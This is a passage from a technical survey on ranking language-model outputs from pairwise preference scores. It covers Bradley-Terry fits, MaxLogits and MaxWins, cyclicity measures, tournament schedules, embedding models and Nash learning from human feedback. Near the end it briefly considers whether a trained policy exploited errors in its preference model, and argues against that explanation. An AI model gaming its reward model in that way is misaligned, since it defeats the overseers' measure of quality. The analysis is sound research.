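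The penalty is necessary when the fit uses verdicts. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the rewards are finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In the first matrix, A never loses, so the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward grows. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* suggests ranking sports teams in such cases by the share of games each would be expected to win if all teams played each other equally often. With a complete matrix, that is the share each actually won.

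For a complete matrix, a Bradley-Terry fit does not produce a new ordering. It is more useful when some comparisons are missing or some pairs have more votes than others, because it accounts for the strength of each response's opponents.

The same method can rank whole language models. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of 20 models and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's probabilities. The usual AlpacaEval method compares each model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues changed the baseline, an average of only 61% of models kept their position. With an adjustment for answer length, using all pairs raised the Kendall correlation with a human-voted ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%.

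### Row averages as the nearest scalar rewards

MaxLogits also amounts to fitting a scalar reward model, but by least squares. Suppose a developer wants the rewards whose differences come closest to the scores, and therefore minimises

Σ_{i<j} [ s(i, j) − (r_i − r_j) ]²

The solution takes three steps:

1. Set the derivative with respect to r_i to zero, which gives Σ_j [ s(i, j) − r_i + r_j ] = 0.
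2. Collect the N copies of r_i to get Σ_j s(i, j) = N r_i − Σ_j r_j.
3. Choose rewards that sum to zero, since only their differences matter. Then r_i = (1/N) Σ_j s(i, j).

Each reward is the average of its row, counting the zero on the diagonal. Skew-symmetry guarantees that the row averages sum to zero, as the third step requires. Jiang, Lim and colleagues derive this result as a special case of a method now usually called HodgeRank, which also handles missing comparisons. (They write the scores with the opposite sign, so their formula has a minus in front.)

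In the first matrix, the least-squares rewards are 0.15 for A, 0.95 for B, −0.425 for C and −0.675 for D. MaxLogits multiplies these by 2N, or 8, so it ranks responses by the scalar rewards whose differences best fit the matrix. If the scores are already differences of rewards, the row averages recover those rewards up to a constant.

MaxLogits also cancels position bias, because f(i, j) − f(j, i) is twice the genuine part of the score.

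MaxWins doesn't have this protection. Suppose the model adds a bonus of 0.3 to whichever response comes first. In the first matrix, A then wins all three comparisons when it comes first, each by 0.5. When A comes second, every rival beats it by 0.1. A gets 3 of its 6 possible points, while B gets 5, because B still beats C and D in both orders and now beats A when B comes first. The bonus changes the MaxWins choice from A to B but doesn't affect the MaxLogits totals.

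### How far the matrix is from any ranking

The least-squares fit leaves a residual for each pair, which is the score minus the difference in rewards. Substituting the row averages for the rewards gives

residual(i, j) = (1/N) Σ_k [ s(i, j) + s(j, k) + s(k, i) ]

Each term is the sum of the scores around a loop of three responses. This sum would be zero if the scores were differences of rewards. For A and B, the loops through C and D each sum to 2.0, so the residual is (2.0 + 2.0)/4 = 1.0. Subtracting this from A's 0.2 lead over B gives −0.8, so the fit puts B ahead by 0.8.

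Jiang, Lim and colleagues summarise the misfit with a cyclicity ratio, the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the squared scores. It is 0 when rewards explain the matrix perfectly and 1 when they explain nothing. The ratio is 2.125/8.37, or 0.25, for the first matrix and 0.30 for the second. The first matrix has a ratio well above 0 even though it has no cycle. The same can happen in Singh and Davidov's three-item example.

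The loop sums can also show which part of a ranking is unreliable. Jiang, Lim and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings and divided a third of each loop's sum by the fitted gap between two films in the loop. Only two of these values exceeded 1 in absolute value, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both involved the gap between *Witness* and *October Sky*, so they concluded that the order of those two films shouldn't be trusted. They also list a cyclicity ratio of 1.15 for one set of scores, which is impossible under their definition, so the ratios reported for this example call for some caution.

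An older measure, the coefficient of consistency, uses only the verdicts. It equals 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible for N items. The first matrix has no cyclic triples and a coefficient of 1. The second has one out of a possible two, so its coefficient is 0.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient because a developer can compute it from the same verdicts that produced the ranking.

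They also warn that a judge can be consistent within one run without producing a repeatable ranking. A judge that picked a random order for each run and answered every comparison by that order would score 1 each time, yet its rankings would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models rank homeless households by their need for services and emergency patients by urgency. Llama had the highest coefficient of consistency on every dataset, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from one run to the next.

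### PairRanker's results under each rule

The appendix of the LLM-Blender paper compares MaxWins and MaxLogits on three conventional tasks. In one of them, a model has to write a sentence that uses a given set of concepts. The scores for all three tasks measure overlap with reference texts.

| Task and text generator | Measure | Before reranking | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, PEGASUS | Rouge-1 | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
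| Summarisation, GPT-3 | Rouge-1 | 37.96 | 40.37 | 40.48 |
| Sentences from concepts, T5-large | CIDEr | 15.48 | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences from concepts, GPT-3 | CIDEr | 11.12 | 13.76 | 14.07 |
| Chinese-English translation, Opus-MT | BLEU | 19.29 | 20.30 | 20.47 |

MaxLogits is ahead of MaxWins in four of the table's five rows, but MaxWins achieves at least 85% of the same improvement in each of those four and is slightly ahead in the fifth. These results support a weaker claim than the one made by Jiang and colleagues, who describe MaxLogits as much better and made it PairRanker's default. Reranking at all mattered much more than the choice of rule. A rule that skips most of the comparisons also came close to MaxWins in every row.

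These experiments compare the two rules by the quality of the text they select, which also depends on the ranker's errors. They don't show how often the rules chose different texts. If the rules usually agreed, a small average difference in quality could hide a larger one on the prompts where they disagreed.

### What each rule needs from the scores

MaxWins uses only the sign of each score. If a model puts every preference on the correct side of 0.5, its MaxWins order is right no matter how overconfident the model is. But small errors can reverse close comparisons. Suppose each score in the first matrix had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A would keep all three of its wins only about 42% of the time, while B's total would stay above A's more than 99.9% of the time.

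MaxLogits requires scores to be comparable in size across pairs. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the ranking, so the model can be overconfident as long as it is equally overconfident on every pair. But one exaggerated score can decide the result. If the model gave A a score of 8 against D instead of 0.2, A's total would be 8.4 and A would overtake B. A reasoning judge's unanimous votes are an extreme case because, without smoothing, they give infinite scores.

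The Borda count limits the effect of such outliers, since no comparison can contribute more than 1. With the exaggerated score, A's probabilities add up to 2.10, still below B's 2.21. But the Borda count depends on the overall scale of the scores. If the model multiplied every score in the original matrix by ten, A's probability of beating each rival would rise from 0.55 to 0.88. A's sum would then be 2.64 and B's 2.12, so A would win. A Bradley-Terry fit to the probabilities would also change its winner from B to A. As a model becomes more overconfident, its probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the Borda count approaches a count of wins.

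The evidence is mixed on whether to keep the probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tested language-model judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. Bradley-Terry fits to bare verdicts often matched or beat fits to the judges' probabilities. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.361 using verdicts and 0.332 using probabilities, perhaps because this judge's probabilities were poorly calibrated. Xu and colleagues found that probabilities gave more accurate results than verdicts, but their main judge was the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, and they averaged its probabilities over both orders and hundreds of instructions.

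*Who can we trust?* also reports that both kinds of fit mostly beat simple averages of the probabilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that averaging the probabilities gives the same order as fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them when the matrix is complete and equally weighted. The advantage over averaging must therefore come from some other difference in the set-up, such as missing comparisons.

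### How a weak candidate can change the winner

Suppose a developer starts with only A and B, and A beats B by 0.2 and wins under every rule. The developer then adds D, which loses to both. A's total becomes 0.4 and B's becomes 1.8, so MaxLogits now picks B. The Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit to probabilities also switch to B. D changes the result because B beats it by a wider margin than A does.

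D doesn't affect the MaxWins or Kemeny choice. A response that loses to everybody gives each rival one extra win, and Kemeny's rule puts it last. But a weak response can matter if it beats the leader. If a fifth response beat A by 0.1 in the first matrix and lost to the other three, A and B would tie with three wins each.

Under Kemeny's rule, removing a candidate generally preserves the order of the others only if that candidate is at the top or bottom of the ranking, although Jiang, Lim and colleagues describe the rule as consistent when candidates drop out. Suppose C beats A by 0.3 in the second matrix instead of 0.2. Kemeny's rule then gives the order B, C, A, D, which contradicts only A's win over B. If the developer removes C, A beats both remaining responses and moves into first place.

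The dependence on weak candidates also gives annotators a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for reward models trained on pooled comparisons. An annotator who wants A to win could claim to prefer D to B. This lowers B's average win rate without changing A's.

The purpose of the ranking determines whether this dependence is a fault. In best-of-N selection, the candidates are random draws from one policy, so a response's average win rate against them estimates how often it would beat another response from that policy. If the policy often writes responses like D, those responses should carry more weight, and B is the better choice in the first matrix, with an average win rate of 0.74 against 0.55 for A. In a pool such as MixInstruct's, which has one answer from each of eleven models, the number of weak answers depends on which models the researchers included. Adding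 another poor model could change the winner without providing any new information about the two best answers.

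## The quadratic cost of comparing many candidates

MaxLogits, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule all need a complete comparison matrix, and the number of cross-encoder calls required to fill one grows quadratically with the number of candidates. N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) calls. That is 20 calls for 5 candidates, 240 for 16 and 4,032 for 64. A scalar reward model scores each candidate once, so it needs 5, 16 and 64 calls.

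### Compute and waiting time

These counts understate the difference, because each call to a cross-encoder reads two responses. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and each response has 400. For 16 candidates, a scalar model reads 16 × 500 = 8,000 tokens, while a cross-encoder reads 240 × 900 = 216,000, or 27 times as many. A causal language model can roughly halve its total by storing its internal state for the prompt and first response, then reusing that state with each second response. PairRM can't do this because its encoder attends in both directions.

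Waiting time is a separate matter. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the calls for a full matrix are independent, so they can run in parallel. With enough hardware, 240 calls take about as long as one, although the total compute is the same. Most cheaper schedules use earlier results to choose later comparisons, which saves compute but forces some calls to wait for others:

| Schedule | Comparisons | N = 16 | N = 64 | Successive rounds for N = 64 |
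|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 2,016 | 1 |
| Swiss | (N/2) log₂ N | 32 | 192 | 6 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 15 | 63 | 6 |
| Single pass | N − 1 | 15 | 63 | 63 |
| One candidate as a fixed anchor | N − 1 | 15 | 63 | 1 |

Judging both orders doubles the number of calls in every row.

### The single pass

To save compute, PairRanker can shuffle the candidates, compare the first two, and keep the winner. It then compares the current winner with each remaining candidate in turn, keeping whichever wins. Jiang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, so a single pass through 30 candidates takes 58 calls instead of 870. In four of the five combinations of task and text generator where they compared MaxWins and MaxLogits, the single pass achieved between 91% and 97% of the improvement from MaxLogits. In the fifth, it did slightly better than MaxLogits.

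If every verdict is right and one candidate beats all the others, a single pass always finds it. A cycle makes the result depend on the starting order. In the cyclic version of the four-candidate matrix, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D:

| Starting order | Results | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A beats B, C beats A, C beats D | C |
| B, C, A, D | B beats C, A beats B, A beats D | A |
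| C, A, B, D | C beats A, B beats C, B beats D | B |

Whichever of A, B and C enters last wins, so shuffling gives each a one-in-three chance. MaxLogits picks B every time.

Position bias can also distort a single pass. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a version for best-of-N selection that makes one call per comparison and always puts the champion first. A model that favours the first response would give the champion an advantage, and one that always picked the first response would return whichever candidate the shuffle put first. Judging both orders removes this advantage but doubles the number of calls. Randomising the order needs no extra calls, but it only turns a consistent advantage into noise.

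### Knockout tournaments

A knockout also needs N − 1 comparisons, because each eliminates one candidate, but the matches within a round can run in parallel. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses a knockout to let a language model choose among its own responses. The paper describes the number of runs as being of the same order as in best-of-N with a separate reward model, though each run reads two responses.

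SLiC-HF used knockout tournaments to produce training pairs, each consisting of the winner and loser of one match. With eight summaries per prompt, Zhao and colleagues ran seven comparisons instead of 28, or about 860,000 instead of 3.4 million over their 123,169 prompts. A wrong verdict mislabels one pair and changes some later matches, but the other pairs remain usable, so it does less harm here than in best-of-N selection.

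Generating fewer candidates is sometimes the easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of summaries per prompt from eight to 64 took nine times as many comparisons, but the share of the trained model's summaries that the ranker preferred to the reference summaries rose only from 86.21% to 86.41%.

Larger pools were more useful for PairJudge RM, the model that labels two mathematics solutions as correct or incorrect. In its knockout, solutions with the same final answer never meet. If the model labels both solutions in a match incorrect, both go out, so 64 solutions need at most 63 matches. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where majority voting means picking the most common answer:

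| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Majority of 16 | Knockout of 16 | Majority of 64 | Knockout of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 77.4 |

Going from 16 to 64 solutions added about 5 points for the two Llama models but only 0.2 for Qwen. On the harder Olympiad Bench, Liu and colleagues report an average of 33.9% for the knockout and 32.8% for majority voting, which uses no judge. Majority voting scored higher in two of the nine settings on that test.

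The draw can decide who wins a knockout, just as the starting order can decide who wins a single pass. In the cyclic example, C wins if A meets B in the first round, B wins if A meets C, and A wins if A meets D. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) proves that with four candidates, changing the draw can make at most three of them win. With eight candidates, or any larger power of two, there are preferences under which every candidate can win. These preferences are specially constructed, so the theorem describes the worst case.

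### What one error costs

With a reliable judge, the extra comparisons in a full matrix add little. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the response with the most wins is acceptable if the pool contains at least one acceptable response and the judge is right about every pair with exactly one acceptable response. Each acceptable response then beats all the unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has fewer wins. Under the same conditions, a knockout or a single pass also selects an acceptable response, because only another acceptable response can eliminate an acceptable one.

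Schedules that use fewer comparisons are more vulnerable to errors. Suppose the best of 16 candidates has an 80% chance of winning any one comparison. If it loses in the first round of a knockout, it is eliminated, even if it would have beaten the other 14 candidates. It needs four wins in a row to take the tournament, and the probability of that is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. In a single pass it may need up to 15 wins in a row, and its chance of winning, averaged over starting positions, is only 0.24. With a full matrix, one loss would still leave it with up to 14 wins.

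*Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that playing one match per round is the worst knockout format for the strongest player. It conjectures that a balanced bracket is the best format in general. PairRanker's single pass also plays one match per round, but it probably did well because many of its errors were between candidates of similar quality, where choosing the worse one lowers quality only slightly.

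Repeating each comparison and taking the majority vote helps if the errors are independent. With five comparisons per match, the best candidate's chance of winning a match rises from 0.80 to 0.94, and its chance of winning the tournament rises from 0.41 to 0.79. The tournament then takes 75 comparisons, still fewer than the 120 needed to compare every pair once.

Closely matched candidates take far more comparisons to separate. *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources* estimates that separating two candidates takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, where ε is the difference between their chances of beating each other. About five comparisons are enough if one candidate wins with probability 0.73 (ε = 0.46), but about 100 are needed if it wins with probability 0.55 (ε = 0.10). The paper's method eliminates candidates in stages and compares the survivors more times, because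 they are harder to separate.

In practice, a judge that misses an error once will often miss it again, so varying the question is a better use of extra calls than repeating it. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* compared the two approaches in knockouts among eight GPT-5.2 answers, using the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge. Asking the same general question five times per match instead of once raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on four tests. Asking five questions about different aspects of the answers, such as logical soundness, raised it by a further 4 to 13 points with the same number of verdicts.

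Even with five aspects, the knockout tournament eliminated many correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At least one of GPT-5.2's 16 answers was correct on 28% of the questions, but the tournament chose a correct one on only 15.3%. The judges preferred the correct answer in 78.4% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. At that rate, a lone correct answer would win all four rounds about 38% of the time.

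### Swiss tournaments

A Swiss tournament lets candidates continue after a defeat. Each round pairs candidates with similar records, and the best record after log₂ N rounds wins. Double elimination is another compromise, in which a candidate goes out after its second loss. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* compared these formats on its test of chess validity, with eight candidates per problem:

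| Format | Matches | GPT-5.2 accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.00 | 98.67 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33 | 98.00 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33 | 99.00 |

Double elimination did best, but its 2.33-point lead with GPT-5.2 is only seven problems out of 300. Five random redraws of the knockout bracket gave accuracies between 68.67% and 71.33%, so the draw could account for much of the difference. On a second chess test, which scored the quality of the chosen move, the knockout was the best of the three formats for GPT-5.2 and the worst for Gemini.

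Xu and colleagues developed a related schedule, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), for ranking whole language models. SWIM places a new model on a leaderboard much like a binary search. It compares the new model with one of similar estimated strength, updates the Bradley-Terry fit, and uses the new estimate to choose the next opponent. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model is compared with 5 others instead of 19. For m models, the number of comparisons per prompt grows in proportion to m log m instead of m².

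SWIM's rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as rankings from comparing all pairs did. But each of its matches averages the judge's verdicts over about 800 prompts, which removes most of the noise. When the candidates are single responses to one prompt, a match may depend on one verdict, and an early mistake could send the search in the wrong direction. The result therefore doesn't show that SWIM would work as well for best-of-N selection.

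### Sorting

Knockouts and single passes find a winner but reveal little about how the rest rank. For a full ranking, Qin and colleagues used the language model's judgments as the comparison step in heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm. They also tried a sliding window, which moves up the list from the bottom and swaps neighbours whenever the model prefers the lower one. One pass moves the best item to the top, and ten passes should put the top ten in order.

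They reranked 100 documents per search query with FLAN-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters. The initial order came from BM25, a keyword-based search method. The scores are NDCG@10, which is 100 when the ten most relevant documents are at the top in the right order:

| Schedule | Comparisons per query | TREC-DL2019 | TREC-DL2019, starting order reversed | Average of seven other collections |
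|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 72.42 | 72.40 | 52.78 |
| Heapsort | roughly 1,000 | 71.88 | – | 49.79 |
| Ten sliding passes | under 1,000 | 72.65 | 64.84 | 53.55 |
| One sliding pass | 99 | 57.58 | 26.04 | – |

Ten sliding passes use a fifth of the comparisons and seem to match all pairs, but part of their score comes from BM25's initial ranking. A pass leaves two neighbours in place whenever the model's judgments of them conflict, so a document that BM25 ranked highly tends to stay near the top. Reversing the initial order lowered the score by almost 8 points. Ten sliding passes also beat all pairs on average across the seven other collections, but only because of Touche, where BM25 alone beat every version of the pairwise method. Without Touche, all pairs would average 56.6 and ten sliding passes 56.2. Responses sampled from a language model come in no useful order, so a developer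 shouldn't expect the same help from the starting order.

Heapsort relies on transitivity to skip comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, heapsort may never compare A with C, so one wrong comparison can misplace several items. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, heapsort scored 67.07, slightly worse than the BM25 order it started from, while comparing all pairs scored 75.70.

### Random subsets and fixed anchors

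A developer can also compare a random sample of the pairs and fit ratings to the results, as *Reward Reasoning Model* suggests for applications that need a rating for every response. All the comparisons can run at once, but many involve candidates that clearly won't be chosen. If each of 64 candidates meets six random opponents, that takes 192 comparisons, the same as a Swiss tournament. An average candidate's win rate then has a standard error of about 0.20, which is too large to separate the leaders. Jiang and colleagues found that the single pass did well with few comparisons, and that MaxLogits on a partly filled matrix overtook it only as the number of comparisons grew.

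A fixed anchor is a single response that the model compares with every candidate. Each candidate gets one score, so the ranking is always transitive, but it depends on the anchor. In the cyclic example, C ranks first with anchor A, A ranks first with anchor B, and B ranks first with anchor C or D. Xu and colleagues' rankings of language models also changed with the baseline. A very weak anchor does little to distinguish the candidates, because they all beat it easily.

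### Embedding models

Embedding models avoid most of this computation without skipping any pairs. In GPM, developed by Zhang and colleagues, the language model runs once per response, so 64 candidates need 64 runs. A fixed formula then gives all 2,016 preference scores, and because it is skew-symmetric, each pair needs to be scored in only one order. The number of scores still grows quadratically, but with eight-number vectors each score takes only about 20 arithmetic operations, while running a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 tokens takes about two trillion. Scoring all the pairs would take as much computation as a single run only with more than 400,000 candidates.

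Adding up each response's scores doesn't even require all the pairs. Because the formula is linear in each vector, a response's total score against all candidates equals its score against the sum of their vectors:

Σ_j s(v_i, v_j) = s(v_i, Σ_j v_j)

A developer can therefore compute the MaxLogits ranking with N products instead of N(N − 1)/2. Counting wins still takes all the pairs, because it depends on the sign of each score. Adding a 65th response takes one more run, whereas a cross-encoder would need 128 more calls to compare it with the other 64 in both orders.

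The drawback is that GPM never processes the two texts together. Suppose two proofs differ only in the sign of one term. A cross-encoder can compare the two versions of that line directly. GPM has to detect the error from one proof alone, without the other proof to show which line matters, and then encode it in a vector of at most eight numbers. If it misses the error, the two vectors will be almost identical, and no formula can recover the difference from them.

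Developers can combine the two designs by using an embedding model to choose a shortlist and a cross-encoder to compare the responses on it. For 64 candidates and a shortlist of four, this takes 64 single-response runs and 12 cross-encoder calls, compared with 4,032 calls for the full matrix. The cross-encoder can't select a response that the embedding model leaves off the shortlist.

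## Treating alignment as a game between policies

A comparison matrix is enough to choose among finished responses, but training needs an objective that covers every response a policy could write. With a scalar reward model, that objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty. A joint model has no reward to average, but averaging its preference probabilities over prompts and sampled responses gives P(π ≻ π′), the probability that policy π beats policy π′.

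### The preference game

Munos and colleagues use this probability as the payoff of a game. One player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′). The other chooses π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The Nash policy solves

max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

The inner minimum is π's win probability against the best reply to it, which is the opponent that beats it most often. This can't exceed 0.5, because the opponent can always copy π and tie. A policy that reaches 0.5 is a Nash policy.

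A policy that always gives the same response may not be able to win at least half the time against every other policy. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.73. Whichever response a policy always gives, one of the other two beats it. But a policy that gives each response a third of the time wins with probability (0.5 + 0.73 + 0.27)/3 = 0.5 against any single response, and therefore against any mixture. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing equally is the only Nash policy.

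A scalar reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair gives all three responses the same reward, so an equal mix scores no better than any other. With the KL penalty added, the best policy is the reference policy, whatever proportions it mixes them in.

### Why a Nash policy always exists

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, studied systems such as search engines that learn from comparisons. They called a random choice that no single option beats more than half the time a von Neumann winner, and proved that one always exists for a finite set of options:

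1. Let M be the matrix with entries 2P − 1, so that a certain win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a certain loss as −1.
2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can limit it. Call this value v.
3. M is skew-symmetric, so the two players are in identical positions. Swapping them turns v into −v, which means v = 0.
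4. Some random choice therefore guarantees the first player an average of at least 0, or a win probability of at least 0.5.

If one response beats all the others, the only von Neumann winner is the policy that always gives that response. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the total probability given to that response and its copies. If a developer adds a copy of C to the cycle above, B has two wins and the others have one each, so counting wins picks B. The von Neumann winner still gives A and B a probability of one third each, and the two copies of C share the remaining third.

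Dudík and colleagues prove that some random mixture of whole policies from the available set is a Nash policy. A single neural network may not be able to reproduce that mixture, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular language model can represent one.

In voting theory, the same solution is called a maximal lottery, which chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery wins a majority against it on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection and gives an example with five voters. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks blue. The Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a scalar reward fitted to all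 pairs favours red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as a drawback of scalar rewards, because a majority prefers blue. But two of the five voters rank blue last, while nobody ranks red below second. The Nash policy respects the majority, which is a different goal from finding a broadly acceptable answer.

The Nash policy doesn't return each group's favorite response in proportion to the group's size. In Condorcet's example with three groups of annotators, Pásztor and colleagues show that each response's Nash probability is 1 minus twice the share of one group. If the groups that rank A, B and C first make up 45%, 45% and 10% of annotators, the policy returns A 80% of the time, although 45% of annotators rank A last. But the policy changes smoothly as the group sizes change. When the groups are nearly equal, moving one percentage point of annotators from the first group to the second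 can switch the highest scalar reward from A to B, but it changes each Nash probability by at most 2 percentage points.

### A fixed opponent or the best reply

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method from 2023, also uses preference probabilities directly, but it trains against a fixed opponent μ, such as the reference policy. Each response y therefore has a single score, P(y ≻ μ), which is its average chance of beating μ. The problem then becomes ordinary reward maximisation with this score as the reward.

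In the form given by Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, IPO's loss for a pair of responses is

[ log( π(y) π_ref(y′) / (π(y′) π_ref(y)) ) − ( P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ) / β ]²

If y beats the opponent 70% of the time and y′ beats it 50% of the time, with β = 0.1, the target for the logarithm is 2. Training therefore aims to make the odds of y over y′ about 7.4 times what they were under the reference policy. The target can't exceed 1/β, so it stays finite even when the judges are unanimous.

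A policy that does well against one opponent may be easy for another to beat. In the cycle, suppose the fixed opponent gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Always giving C beats this opponent with probability 0.59, the most any policy can achieve, but loses to always giving B with probability 0.73. The Nash policy beats the fixed opponent only half the time, but no opponent can beat the Nash policy more than half the time.

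### Nash learning from human feedback

In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref)

The penalty keeps both policies near the reference policy, where the preference model is likely to be most accurate. It also makes the solution unique. Munos and colleagues prove this with variational inequalities, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose the game had two different Nash policies. Each would score exactly 0.5 against the other. Against the first policy, an equal mixture of the two would have a preference term equal to the average of theirs, but its KL penalty would be smaller than their average penalty because KL is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score more than 0.5, which no policy can do against a Nash policy.

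The unique solution satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

This is the formula for the best policy under a scalar reward, with the reward replaced by the response's chance of beating a response drawn from that same policy. In the cycle, if the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and β = 0.1, the solution gives them probabilities of 0.43, 0.19 and 0.38. As β approaches zero, all three probabilities approach one third.

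### The Nash-MD update

Training a policy against its current self can fail to settle, because each improvement changes the opponent. In a cycle, the policy may keep shifting from A to C to B and back. The average of all the policies along the way often converges, but using that average would mean storing many copies of a language model. Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent) instead plays against a mixture of the current policy π_t and the reference policy. With step size η, one update has two parts:

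1. Form the opponent, π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Set the new policy to π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × e^(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, meaning that it averages their log-probabilities instead of their probabilities. If the current policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy gives each 0.5, an equally weighted geometric mixture gives them 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary average would give 0.7 and 0.3.

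Munos and colleagues prove that each update brings the policy closer to the solution, up to a small error:

KL(π*, π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²

If the step size shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy approaches the solution, with no need to store or average earlier ones. Unlike the guarantee for a related method called MTPO, the bound doesn't depend on how rare a response is under the reference policy. This matters because language models give most texts a tiny probability. But the bound is loose for small β. With β = 0.008, the value in the experiment below, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates.

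The theorem assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities. For language models, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the current policy and one from the geometric mixture, then use a policy gradient to increase the preference probability minus the KL penalty. They can't sample exactly from the mixture over whole responses, so they mix the two models' logits one token at a time. This gives a somewhat different opponent, and they leave the effect of that change to future work.

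### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a T5 model fine-tuned on example summaries, which also served as the reference policy, and trained each version for 10,000 steps. The training signal came from their 3-billion-parameter pairwise preference model. A baseline used reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model of the same size. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, which compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The table shows how often the policy in each row won:

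| Opponent during training | Against the initial policy | Against the scalar-reward baseline | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scalar-reward baseline) | 99.0 | – | 51.1 |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | – |
| Mixture, 12.5% initial policy | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Mixture, 25% | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Mixture, 37.5% | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Mixture, 50% | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
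| Mixture, 75% | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Initial policy only | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The policy with a 12.5% mixture beat all 13 others in the tournament. Its lead over the baseline well exceeds the sampling error of about 2 points, but it is weaker evidence that treating alignment as a game helps. The scalar and pairwise models had different accuracies, and results across the mixtures were uneven, perhaps because training runs vary. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment illustrates the method and doesn't establish that it is better than scalar rewards.

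The policy trained only against the initial policy did worst, even against that opponent. A weak training signal is a more likely explanation than the one Munos and colleagues suggest, that the policy exploited errors in the preference model. Once a policy beats a poor opponent nearly every time, further comparisons with that opponent give little information about which of the policy's good responses are best. A policy that exploited the preference model's errors should have scored well under the model it trained with, but this one came last there too, at 93.3% after the KL penalty, compared with 98.1% for self-play.

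Later self-play methods, including SPPO and DNO, replace this policy-gradient step with other updates.

### Objections to the Nash policy

A Nash policy may give different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where users need consistency. However, language models already sample their responses, and a Nash policy without a KL penalty randomizes only when no response beats all the others. If judges reliably prefer the correct answer to a factual question, that policy always gives it. Randomizing is harder to defend when preferences form a cycle because of the judge's errors, since the policy then gives worse answers part of the time for no benefit.

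Another objection is that a win counts the same whether the margin is large or small. An example from Munos and colleagues shows the effect even when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a constraint forces the policy to give A twice as often as B. Giving A two thirds of the time and B one third yields an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving C. But always giving C wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mixture. B's large reward raises the mixture's average, but B still counts for at most one win in each comparison.

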